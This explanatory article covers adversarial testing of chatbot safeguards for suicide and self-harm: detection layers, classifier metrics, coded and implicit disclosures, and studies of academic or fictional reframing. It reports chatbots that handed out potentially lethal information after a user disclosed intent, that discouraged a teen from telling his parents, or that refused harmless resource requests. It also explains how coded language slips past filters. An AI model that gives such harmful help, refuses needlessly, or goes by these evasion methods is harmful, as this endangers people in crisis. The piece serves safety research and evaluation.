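# Adversarial Testing of Chatbot Safeguards for Suicide and Self-Harm

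## What are crisis-detection safeguards, and what does it mean to red-team them?

A crisis-detection safeguard is any part of a chatbot product that detects signs of suicide or self-harm risk and changes what the product does. It may withhold an answer, show a helpline number or alert another person. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a safeguard fail to find its weaknesses before they cause harm. Chatbot makers red-team their own products, and academic researchers, clinicians and child-safety groups also test them. Most of the work concerns general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many people use these as mental-health tools, although their makers do not sell them as such. Self-harm includes non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI), which is deliberate self-injury without intent to die. Clinicians distinguish NSSI from suicidal behaviour,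 though the two often occur in the same person.

A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom. Readers elsewhere can find a service through the online directory Find a Helpline. Anyone in immediate danger can call their local emergency number.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, which comes to 1.2 million people a week, as The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change materially as its methods matured. The estimate also relies on a detection system and counts only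 explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who only hint. Nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults report using chatbots for mental health advice or support, according to Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*.

Several deaths brought the subject to public attention. KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* recounts that a Florida mother sued the chatbot maker Character.AI for wrongful death in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had given their son guidance on ending his life, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. OpenAI published an account of its safeguards and their weak points that month and later introduced parental controls.

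On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. By 1 December the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI in mid-October over a variety of alleged illegal activities. Legislators have begun to write duties for chatbot makers into law. The complaints are allegations, and checking such claims against a product requires knowing which parts of it were supposed to act.

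### One message through the layers

Suppose a user writes that they lost their job last week and that their family would be better off without them. The message never mentions suicide, but it is an implicit disclosure, a sign of risk conveyed through hints, metaphor or circumstances rather than an explicit statement. A clinician would probably take it seriously. In the interpersonal theory of suicide, a desire to die can arise when someone feels both that they are a burden and that they do not belong. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists both feelings among the signals that are harder to detect than a plain statement.

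The simplest layer is the keyword trigger, a rule that fires when a single message contains a word or phrase on a fixed list. It then gives a fixed response, either showing a helpline or blocking the request. It would not fire on the message about the lost job. Search engines have shown crisis numbers for more than a decade. Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed the public policies of six large developers in early 2026 and report that all six had at least some filter that reacts to words or phrases in a single message.

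A safety classifier might do better. This is a model, separate from the chatbot, that is trained to score a message or conversation for risk. Because it learned from examples instead of a list, it can raise the message's score even though no listed word appears. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, from December 2025, describes a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. According to a protocol Anthropic has published, its detection also covers users who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. A score has an effect only if it reaches a threshold.

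OpenAI also runs classifiers on the chatbot's replies and blocks those that break its rules, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company conceded that some replies that should have been blocked had got through, usually because the classifier had underestimated their severity. Detection can also change which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company said applied its safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025).

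The chatbot's own trained behaviour is another safeguard, and the only automated layer that can ask the user a question. The model bases its reply on the conversation so far. Anthropic shapes this behaviour with a system prompt (instructions that precede every conversation) and with reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers during training. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language, and it also trains them to direct users to a helpline. A good reply to the message about the lost job would acknowledge what the person said and ask plainly whether they are thinking about suicide. Training makes such a reply likely but not certain, and OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of the training can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

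On Claude.ai, a classifier alarm also brings up a crisis banner that points to phone, text and chat services in the user's country, though the user must choose to contact them. The services come from a network that the company ThroughLine maintains across more than 170 countries. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* also mentions a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments when thoughts of suicide or self-harm come up.

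The last layer of safeguards alerts another person. ChatGPT can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extended such alerts to adult users. The user names one adult in advance, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to review the case in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up, without a transcript. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

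An alert has many preconditions, and it can fail if any of them is not met. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* points out that parents get no notifications about their teenagers if they have not linked accounts. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting up a trusted contact may be difficult for someone in crisis. A month later, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the parental alerts had not worked as promised.

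The five layers are not independent. The banner and the alert both depend on automated detection. If the message about the lost job scores below the threshold, neither appears, and everything depends on how the chatbot replies. Testers therefore need to know which layers a test reaches. Anthropic runs its evaluations without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. A researcher who sends messages directly to a model through a programming interface will never see the banner. Both methods are reasonable, but neither shows what a user of the finished product would have seen.

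### Missed risk, harmful help and false alarms

Missed risk means a user shows signs of danger and the product doesn't respond to them. The chatbot might answer the message about the lost job with tips on writing a CV. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study of indirect messages of roughly this kind, in which chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time.

Harmful help is a response that makes an attempt or an injury more likely by giving dangerous information, encouragement, or advice to keep quiet. Zuromski and colleagues write that a chatbot discouraged the 16-year-old who died in 2025 from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. A chatbot can give harmful help even after it has correctly detected the risk, so a test that stops when it refers the user to a hotline would miss this failure. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a hotline when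 someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, offers an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

A false alarm denies an answer to someone who is not in crisis, such as a student, a bereaved relative or a novelist. In a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and that ChatGPT refused to name good online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. The second refusal is especially hard to defend, because the people most likely to ask that question are the people the safeguard is meant to protect.

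In the same study, clinicians sorted the questions by risk. All three chatbots declined the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. The models hardly distinguished between the levels in between, and were about as likely to answer a high-risk question directly as a very-low-risk one. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of eleven studies, found this pattern across several model families, with errors in both directions.

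The models in the RAND study (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are now old. By late 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and refused only 0.075% of benign requests. Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, and they cover the two ends of the risk scale, where the older models already did best. Anthropic also tests ambiguous messages, such as fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress, but it gives no comparable score for them and says the appropriate response is not always clear-cut.

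### Recall, precision and attack success rate

Three numbers describe most test results. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true risk cases that the safeguard catches. Precision is the share of the safeguard's alarms that are true risk cases. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure the testers were looking for.

In an invented test set of 1,000 conversations, 100 involve real risk. The safeguard raises 120 alarms, and 80 of them are correct. Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is 80 out of 120, or about 67%. The safeguard misses 20 people at risk and raises alarms for 40 people who are not.

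Now suppose a red team takes 50 of the 80 conversations that the safeguard caught and rewrites each in vaguer language, keeping the danger the same. The safeguard misses 15 of the 50, so the attack success rate is 30%. Recall depends on how the people in the test set talk. If all 80 conversations had used the vaguer wording and the safeguard had missed them at the same rate, it would have caught only 56, and recall would have dropped from 80% to 56%.

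Lowering the classifier's threshold would raise recall but also produce more false alarms. OpenAI says that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, especially because real crises make up a tiny share of all conversations.

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how the testers chose their attempts. OpenAI chooses test conversations that are highly likely to draw out bad replies. In more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. The 9% failure rate applies to these hard cases, and OpenAI says such rates do not represent average traffic. A low failure rate on easy cases would likewise not prove that a chatbot is safe.

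### The distressed person as adversary

AI borrowed red-teaming from security, along with its vocabulary of attacks and adversaries, but much of the security model fits chatbot safeguards for suicide and self-harm poorly. In security testing, the attacker wants something the system protects, knows that a defence exists and tries to get past it. The defender succeeds by keeping the attacker out.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If a safeguard fails to detect risk in what someone like her writes, the likely cause is the ordinary way people talk about pain, not a deliberate attack. Teenagers especially tend to disclose indirectly, in a relaxed tone and a little at a time, and Zuromski and colleagues conclude that chatbots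 often fail to detect risk under these conditions.

Other users want an answer that the chatbot has refused, so they rephrase the request. Zuromski and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers first stated that the user was at high risk, then recast the request as hypothetical or academic. Many models disregarded the earlier statement. Security testers call this a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's rules, but Zuromski and colleagues note that it also resembles the way a person might naturally redirect a conversation. Sometimes the person using a jailbreak is also the person at risk. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards while actively suicidal. People also have reasons to play down their danger that are unrelated to filters, and some fear that an honest answer will lead to a police visit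 or an involuntary hospital stay.

Blocking a request and locking out the user may protect a bank from an attacker, but doing the same to someone in crisis can abandon them at the worst moment. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off the conversation may itself be a harm. Refusing a request withholds dangerous information, which matters, but a chatbot that only refuses can still fail the user. Referring the user to a helpline doesn't guarantee that they get help either. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during crises. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing.

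Testers need a standard of success other than keeping the user out, and they have mostly borrowed from clinical practice. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) gives clinicians a common language for severity, from a passive wish to be dead, through active thoughts, planning and intent, to preparation and an attempt. A person can move in either direction within a single conversation. A test set with only "suicidal" and "not suicidal" messages misses most of that range. One model for the chatbot's reply is QPR (question, persuade, refer), a method for people without clinical training, who ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and refer them to it. Clinicians also write safety plans with their patients, covering warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. In a warm handoff, they connect the patient to the next source of care themselves instead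 of just giving them a phone number.

In 2025, Santos and colleagues worked with four licensed mental health professionals to turn such ideas into a checklist of five behaviours to look for in a reply: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the user to seek help, naming specific resources and inviting the user to keep talking. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the six chatbots in that study showed many of these behaviours, but few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues used the same checklist on an open model, OLMo-2-32b, and found that it became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk increased, which is the opposite of what clinicians advise. Some newer models do better on tests that measure more than refusal. Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing,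 and in late 2025 it rated Opus 4.5's responses appropriate in 86% of multi-message scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1.

Even clinicians cannot say in advance which people at high risk will die by suicide. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that three or four in every hundred do so within a couple of years. A red team therefore cannot check whether a product correctly judged who would attempt suicide, but it can check whether the product picked up what a person disclosed and whether the reply met a standard that clinicians would recognise.

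## Why do keyword lists and classifiers miss reworded and coded distress?

A keyword trigger compares characters without interpreting their meaning. The program searches each message, usually after converting it to lower case, for every entry on its list. A harmless example can show how this fails without helping anyone evade a real filter. Suppose a trigger is meant to detect people talking about cake, and its list contains only the word "cake".

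A search for the word "cake" misses misspellings ("caek"), synonyms ("gateau"), slang names and words from other languages ("Kuchen"). It also misses descriptions that don't name cake, such as "the thing with candles that everyone sang to", and private codes, such as two friends agreeing to call cake "Tuesday". Yet it matches "pancakes" and "boots caked in mud" because they contain the same letters.

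Programmers can fix some of these errors. A spelling corrector changes "caek" to "cake", a dictionary supplies the German word, and matching only whole words stops "pancakes" from being flagged. These fixes work because a rule connects the new form to the listed word. No such rule exists for the candles or for "Tuesday". A human reader understands the candles by knowing about birthdays, but can understand "Tuesday" only if they were there last summer.

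People express distress in all of these ways, often without thinking about a filter. The message about the lost job in the previous section, like the candles example, describes the danger without naming it. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) lists metaphor, sarcasm and subtly distorted thinking among the ways people convey suicidal thoughts implicitly. Young people also ask for advice about a friend when the trouble may be their own, and use proxy words to avoid judgement and see how the listener reacts. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) built these habits into its test questions.

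In the summer of 2024, six of the seven chatbots that Campbell and colleagues tested gave the 988 number in response to a story that disguised who was in danger. But the story used the word "suicidal", so a keyword filter could have caught it too. Other people disclose nothing, and a safeguard that relies on their words cannot detect their risk. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations.

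### The cost of a longer list

Developers can add entries to a keyword list to catch more wordings, but the least ambiguous phrases are probably on the list already, so later additions tend to be phrases that people also use for other things.

In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 1,000 come from people at risk. A new phrase appears in 1% of the risky messages and 0.1% of the rest. Adding it to the keyword list catches 10 more risky messages but raises 999 false alarms, even though the phrase is ten times as common among people at risk. Even a product that only shows a banner would give a helpline number to 999 people who had no reason to expect one, and blocking their conversations would be much worse.

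Lists also go out of date, partly because people stop using the terms that lists catch. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, point out that people replace euphemisms and code words once these become recognisable. Linguists use the term "euphemism treadmill" for a related process, in which polite substitutes stop sounding polite and are replaced in turn. A developer who adds last year's slang to a list will catch only the people who still use it.

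A short keyword list is still a reasonable minimum for detecting plain statements of distress. It needs very little computing power, anyone can inspect it, and it catches a listed phrase every time.

### What a classifier learns from its examples

A safety classifier handles synonyms better than a keyword list does. Many classifiers build on BERT, a small 2018 language model that gives similar numerical representations to words used in similar ways. But a classifier learns whatever features separate the examples labelled risky from those labelled harmless, and those features may not indicate danger.

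In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) built a BERT-based self-harm detector using 40,000 Reddit posts. They labeled posts from a forum about suicide as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On posts held back from training, the detector had a recall of 96% and a precision of 98%.

Zhang and Ren then had another language model paraphrase the test posts. Recall fell to 70%, while precision hardly changed. By an automatic measure of similarity, more than 98% of the paraphrases stayed close in meaning to the originals, so the detector seems to have depended heavily on wording. Some of the loss may also have occurred because the paraphrases left out signs of distress. In one example they print, the paraphrase omits the writer's remarks about feeling alone, which a clinician would also have wanted to read.

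The detector did much worse when Zhang and Ren ran it on 20,000 prompts and replies from internal logs of language-model use, where recall was 36% and precision 30%. Those percentages are consistent with 89 true cases, of which the detector caught 32, and 74 false alarms. Its accuracy (the share of all entries it classified correctly) was still 99.35%, but accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of safeguard when so few entries involve self-harm. A detector that never fired would have scored slightly higher, at 99.56%.

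Zhang and Ren recovered most of the lost performance by collecting false alarms from the logs, labelling them neutral and adding them to the training data. Recall on the logs rose to 93% and precision to 82%. Recall improved even though they added no new examples of self-harm, probably because the first detector had partly learned to tell one Reddit forum from the other, and the new examples forced it to learn features more closely related to self-harm. The added examples came from the same logs as the test, so the result doesn't show that the detector would work as well on another product. The test also included only entries on which all five annotators agreed, which makes the labels reliable but excludes the ambiguous messages where implicit risk is most likely to be found.

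General-purpose safety classifiers may have very little self-harm content in their training data. Zhang and Ren note that Meta trained the first version of Llama Guard, its open safety classifier, on about 10,200 prompts in 2023, and fewer than 100 of them concerned self-harm.

Newer classifiers vary widely in how well they detect suicide and self-harm content. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 of them on 79,331 texts covering eight kinds of harm. Average recall on suicide and self-harm was 78%, the highest of the eight categories. Eight models exceeded 90%, and the best reached 99%. The worst, at 5%, was a hate-speech detector that wasn't designed to detect self-harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy supplied by the developer, caught 61%.

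These figures rest on 173 self-harm texts from one dataset. All of the texts are unsafe, so the figures don't measure false alarms on the subject. They don't measure performance on implicit self-harm either. Harsh and colleagues also report that the current Llama Guard misses 19% of texts in explicit categories of harm and 83% in implicit ones, and they suspect that it relies on keywords. But they classify whole categories as explicit or implicit, not individual texts, and judging by their figures, self-harm is in the explicit group. The 83% seems to come mostly from harassment, threats and profanity, even though profanity is usually explicit.

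### Explicit and implicit disclosures

Song and colleagues directly compared how well a BERT classifier detects explicit and implicit suicidal thoughts. The explicit test used posts from the same two kinds of Reddit forum, and the implicit test used 1,605 posts that a language model had written to convey suicidal thoughts indirectly. The classifier, trained on the Reddit posts, had a recall of 96.7% on the explicit test and 88.5% on the implicit one, so its miss rate was more than three times as high on the implicit posts.

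GPT-5, with no special training and a prompt asking for balanced expert judgement, did far worse. Its recall was 84.8% on the Reddit posts and 51.7% on the implicit ones. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model given the same kind of prompt, had higher recall on the implicit posts (94.0%) than on the Reddit posts (90.5%). Implicit wording is evidently not harder for every model, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will do.

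Prompting matters at least as much. When Song and colleagues told GPT-5 to treat anything doubtful as suicidal, its recall on the implicit posts jumped to 99%. But on the Reddit posts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was only 71%. With recall near 100%, that implies a precision of about 55%. This is little better than flagging every post, which would have given a precision of 50% because half of the posts came from the suicide forum.

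The implicit test could not have revealed this because it contains no harmless posts, so a system that flagged everything would score perfectly. Song and colleagues' two-stage system, which combines BERT with other models, reached a recall of more than 99% on these posts, but recall doesn't measure how many exhausted or grieving people it would also flag. It is also unclear whether the hints a language model writes resemble the ones people actually drop. The gap between explicit and implicit cases is real for some systems, but its size in ordinary use is uncertain.

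A similar gap appears in a classifier built to detect suicide risk. In July 2026 the Montreal research institute Mila and the open-source safety organisation ROOST released an early version of Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail. Mila (2026) argued that general content filters are not enough, partly because suicide risk is harder to identify when users write in code or test boundaries. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples kept out of training. On a smaller set of indirect and coded cases written by people, recall was around 0.89, so the guardrail missed about one in nine, compared with roughly one in a hundred of the synthetic cases.

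The drop is unsurprising because Mila trained the guardrail on synthetic text, which synthetic test examples probably resemble more closely than examples written by people do. For a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor, 0.89 is a respectable result, though ROOST's announcement doesn't include the size of the handmade set or the false alarms on it.

The guardrail checks individual chatbot replies for encouragement or instructions, and it does not read the user's messages. If a user asks for something dangerous in coded language and the chatbot answers in plain words, the guardrail can catch the answer without decoding the question. It loses this advantage if the chatbot adopts the user's code. It is also not designed to flag a user who hints at despair and receives a cheerful, harmless reply. Mila and ROOST plan later versions that read user input and whole conversations.

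### How people put meaning into code

Unlike a person who hints, a person who writes in code states the meaning, but in a form that only some readers can decode. Firoozfar and colleagues call this indirect linguistic encoding and classify it by how the writer hides the meaning and how a reader recovers it. They deliberately leave out the writer's motive and subject. Their taxonomy has 11 classes and 33 finer mechanisms. The classes fall roughly into four groups according to what a reader needs to recover the meaning, and the cake example can illustrate all of them.

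| What the reader needs | Classes in the taxonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To recognise the look or sound of the original | Orthographic transformation; phonetic substitution; pictorial and symbolic encoding | "c4ke", or a picture of a cake |
| A rule, a second language or a feel for word parts | Formal compression; formal encoding systems; cross-linguistic transformation; morpho-lexical encoding | "Kuchen" |
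| Knowledge that a group shares | Conventional sign reassignment; referential alias encoding | "Tuesday" |
| Inference from the context | Semantic circumlocution; metaphorical and metonymic encoding | The thing with the candles |

A longer keyword list and a spelling corrector can catch much of the top half of the table. They miss the bottom half, except for codes that have become common enough for someone to record, and users may have dropped those codes by then. Of the 1,737 coded expressions that Firoozfar and colleagues found, 15% combined two or more mechanisms.

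They then tested whether the taxonomy helps language models find coded posts. Two annotators labeled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and three models current in spring 2026 classified the same posts with and without descriptions of the mechanisms. GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% of posts correctly with no taxonomy and 84.3% with the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by only one point, from 82.2% to 83.2%. Older statistical classifiers stayed below 69%. Two narrower taxonomies from earlier research made GPT-5.4 slightly worse than no taxonomy, perhaps because a partial taxonomy, much like a partial word list, draws attention away from whatever it omits.

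Recent models are therefore much better than the old tools at recognising that a post contains coded language, but they are less good at finding the coded expression itself. Even with the full taxonomy, all three models missed more than a third of the expressions annotators had marked. In 800 Chinese reviews, GPT-5.4 found 36% of the marked expressions with the taxonomy and 12% without it. As GPT-5.4's recall rose on the English expressions, its precision fell from 79% to 71%.

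The posts covered many subjects, so these figures do not measure how well the models detect suicide risk. Coded language also does not imply danger. Firoozfar and colleagues warn that vulnerable people also write in code to protect themselves, and that this kind of detector should not trigger enforcement automatically. A chatbot would do better to respond to a coded message with a gentle question than to block it.

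### Being understood and being detected

The best-known code of this kind is algospeak, the respellings and substitutes that people use on social media to get past automated moderation. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes a trade-off in which altering a message more makes a detector less likely to flag it but also leaves fewer people able to understand it.

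They express the trade-off mathematically. Let d be the amount of alteration, U(d) the share of intended readers who still understand the message, and D(d) the probability that the detector flags it. The writer looks for the d that maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)). In an example with invented numbers, moderate alteration scores highest. A plain message that everyone understands and the detector flags 95% of the time scores 0.05. A moderately altered message that 80% understand and the detector flags 30% of the time scores 0.56. A heavily altered message that 10% understand and the detector flags 5% of the time scores about 0.1.

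As a message is altered more, the share of readers who understand it falls along an S-shaped curve. Fillies and colleagues approximate this share as U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))), where d is the amount of alteration, α sets how steeply understanding falls, and β is the amount of alteration at which half the readers no longer understand the message. Readers who share more background with the writer have a higher β, so they can follow a more heavily altered message.

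Fillies and colleagues altered 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways and at five strengths, giving 700 items, then had seven language models classify the items and try to reconstruct the original words. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and technique, and reconstruction fell significantly in 33. Simple respellings had little effect, but unfamiliar code words had a larger one. For GPT-4o mini, one code word cut correct reconstruction to 40%, while it took an average of 2.7 to get half the sentences past the classifier. On these numbers, a reader who doesn't know the code words loses the meaning well before the classifier stops flagging the sentence, so they are useful only among readers who already know them. The models stood in for human readers, so results for people may differ.

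Fillies and colleagues assume a malicious writer who knows about the filter, distorts the message on purpose and wants to reach as many people as possible. Like the security attacker in the previous section, this writer has little in common with most distressed people who write to a chatbot. Distressed users are writing to one reader, so reach doesn't matter. Some want that reader to understand only half of what they mean, at least until they have seen how it reacts, and the teenager asking about a "friend" is hiding from the listener rather than from a machine. The largest difference is in the effect of being detected. Someone spreading misinformation only loses by being flagged. For someone in distress, a flag may bring a helpline number they need or an intervention they fear, and the same person may want and dread both. The formula doesn't account for writers who partly hope to be detected.

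Fillies and colleagues also borrow the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between the addressee, whom a speaker wants to reach, and the bystander, who overhears. This distinction fits chatbot products very well, since the conversational model is the addressee and the safety classifier is the bystander. Clark also held that people who talk together build up common ground, which raises β in the formula. A user can therefore teach the chatbot a code during a conversation. A classifier that scores later messages without access to that exchange has no more common ground with the user than a stranger would.

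*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. One user had explained a private code of shapes, symbols and colours that stood for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and degrees of danger, and later wrote only in the symbols. The safety classifier did not respond because nothing in those messages stated any risk, but the conversational model recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

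No word list could have contained that code, because the user had made it up. The user also explained it to the chatbot, which someone trying to evade detection would have had no reason to do. The code seems more like a way to tell the chatbot, which had agreed to learn it, something that was hard to say in words.

### Would a larger model solve the problem?

The case of the private symbols suggests having a capable model read the whole conversation. The models that Firoozfar and colleagues tested beat the older classifiers by a wide margin, even without a taxonomy. A model that has read an explanation of a code can also apply it, which a keyword list cannot do.

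But Harsh and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the size of a safety classifier and its recall (r = 0.21 across 14 models). A classifier with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, had the best overall recall, and the largest, with 20 billion, came second to last. All 14 are small compared with the leading chatbots, so much larger models might still do better. However, GPT-5, a leading model when Song and colleagues tested it in 2025, still missed nearly half of the implicit posts with the balanced prompt. It may have done so badly because it saw single posts with no surrounding conversation, but a user's first message to a chatbot also has no conversation before it.

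Context helps a model understand a code only when it includes the information needed to interpret that code. Ash's user had supplied this information, but a model lacks it when the code comes from a user's group of friends or was explained in an earlier conversation that the model can no longer read. A model that reads more of the conversation can also still miss distress. In the same audit, the conversational model gave no crisis resources in a session that ended with an ambiguous abbreviation, which clinicians later judged to be about self-harm.

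Running a large model on every message is also expensive, so developers often put a cheaper classifier first and send only some messages to a stronger model. In Song and colleagues' system, BERT classifies short posts when its confidence is high and passes on long or uncertain ones. It classified about two-thirds of the Reddit test posts without passing them on. Similarly, Ash uses a fast model to flag messages and a slower language model to check the flagged ones.

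In such a design, a short message coded in private symbols may look ordinary to the fast model and never reach the stronger one. Song and colleagues' results don't show how often this would happen, because all of their implicit posts went to the second stage. Those posts also averaged 420 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a coded message to a chatbot may be a single line. A red team that tests only the stronger model would miss this failure.

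Even when the conversational model detects distress, the rest of the product may not respond. Only the classifier can trigger Ash's crisis banner, so in the case of the private symbols no banner appeared and the user's help came from the chatbot's reply. Slingshot could let the conversational model trigger the banner too, which would have covered this user. It should still keep the separate classifier, which is meant to catch conversations where the chatbot makes mistakes.

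## Why can a new stated purpose get a refused request answered?

Reframing means repeating a refused request with a new stated purpose, such as research or fiction. Unlike the coded messages in the previous section, a reframed request can use plain words. It succeeds when a safeguard evaluates each message mostly by the latest stated purpose and doesn't account for the risk the user disclosed earlier.

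When a user discloses an intention to self-harm, a chatbot may refuse a request and then answer it once the user mentions a university essay. The chatbot has mistakenly treated the essay as a correction of the disclosure. The essay may well be real, but it doesn't mean the user no longer intends to self-harm. Similarly, a waiter who has refused to serve walnut cake to a diner with a severe nut allergy shouldn't bring it when the diner mentions that they are reviewing the restaurant, because they are still allergic to nuts.

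A classifier that scores messages one at a time will probably miss this, because the message about the essay looks like one any student might send. The chatbot can read the earlier disclosure, but it also has to consider why someone is asking, since a nurse, a crime novelist and a grieving brother may need different answers to the same question. It can't check whether the stated purpose is true, and a true purpose doesn't rule out danger, since psychology students can be suicidal too.

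Testers try several kinds of stated purpose. An academic framing presents the request as study or debate, a fictional one makes it part of a story or role-play, and a third-person one makes it about somebody else. All three change who the answer seems to be for. In a practical task, the user asks the chatbot to produce something, such as a letter or a poem. The request can still make clear who is at risk, but the chatbot may focus on doing the task well.

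### Six chatbots in 2025

In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) tested academic and hypothetical framings on six chatbots. They wrote two scripts by hand, one about self-harm and one about suicide, and refined them by trial and error. In each script, the user first stated their intent clearly and later played it down.

In the self-harm scenario, four of the six chatbots gave harmful information: the paid version of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paid ChatGPT and Perplexity also did so in the suicide scenario. The free version of ChatGPT and Pi kept refusing in both scenarios and pointed the user to help. According to the paper's introduction, five chatbots failed at least once, but its results show four.

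The failures varied widely in severity. Claude gave a high-level academic account of self-harm without explicit methods, and Gemini gave overviews but refused to expand them into a detailed list. In the suicide scenario, the paid ChatGPT and Perplexity both tailored dangerous information to the user, and a practising doctor who reviewed the material confirmed that it could contribute to lethal harm. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they set no quantitative threshold for failure, so a cautious overview and a personalised answer count the same in their results. They also adjusted some messages to suit particular chatbots, and they report only one outcome for each chatbot and scenario. The study proves that the weakness existed in 2025 but doesn't measure how often it appeared.

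The user in these scripts adds research as another reason for the same inquiry, without taking back the original statement or claiming to have been doing research all along. Schoene and Canca offer two explanations for why this worked. The model might have failed to retain the disclosure, which they consider unlikely because it retained other parts of the conversation, or it might have given the academic purpose more weight than the stated intent. They could only infer this from the replies, since the companies don't publish how their models work.

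### The same scripts in 2026

Stamatis and colleagues, who audited the mental health chatbot Ash (see the previous section), also ran the two published scripts on newer models, 100 times each. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Ash replied safely between 98.9% and 100% of the time. DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 also came close to 100%.

Improvements in newer models can explain at most part of the difference, because GPT-4o, the model behind the worst failures of 2025, did just as well, with 99.4% safe replies on self-harm and at least 99.9% on suicide.

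There are several possible explanations. Stamatis and colleagues reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, while Schoene and Canca used ChatGPT, and OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies. The replication also followed a fixed script, which couldn't adapt as a person would. If a model refuses early on, the later messages refer to an answer it never gave. Schoene and Canca also left the prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper, so the published scripts may be weaker than the ones they used.

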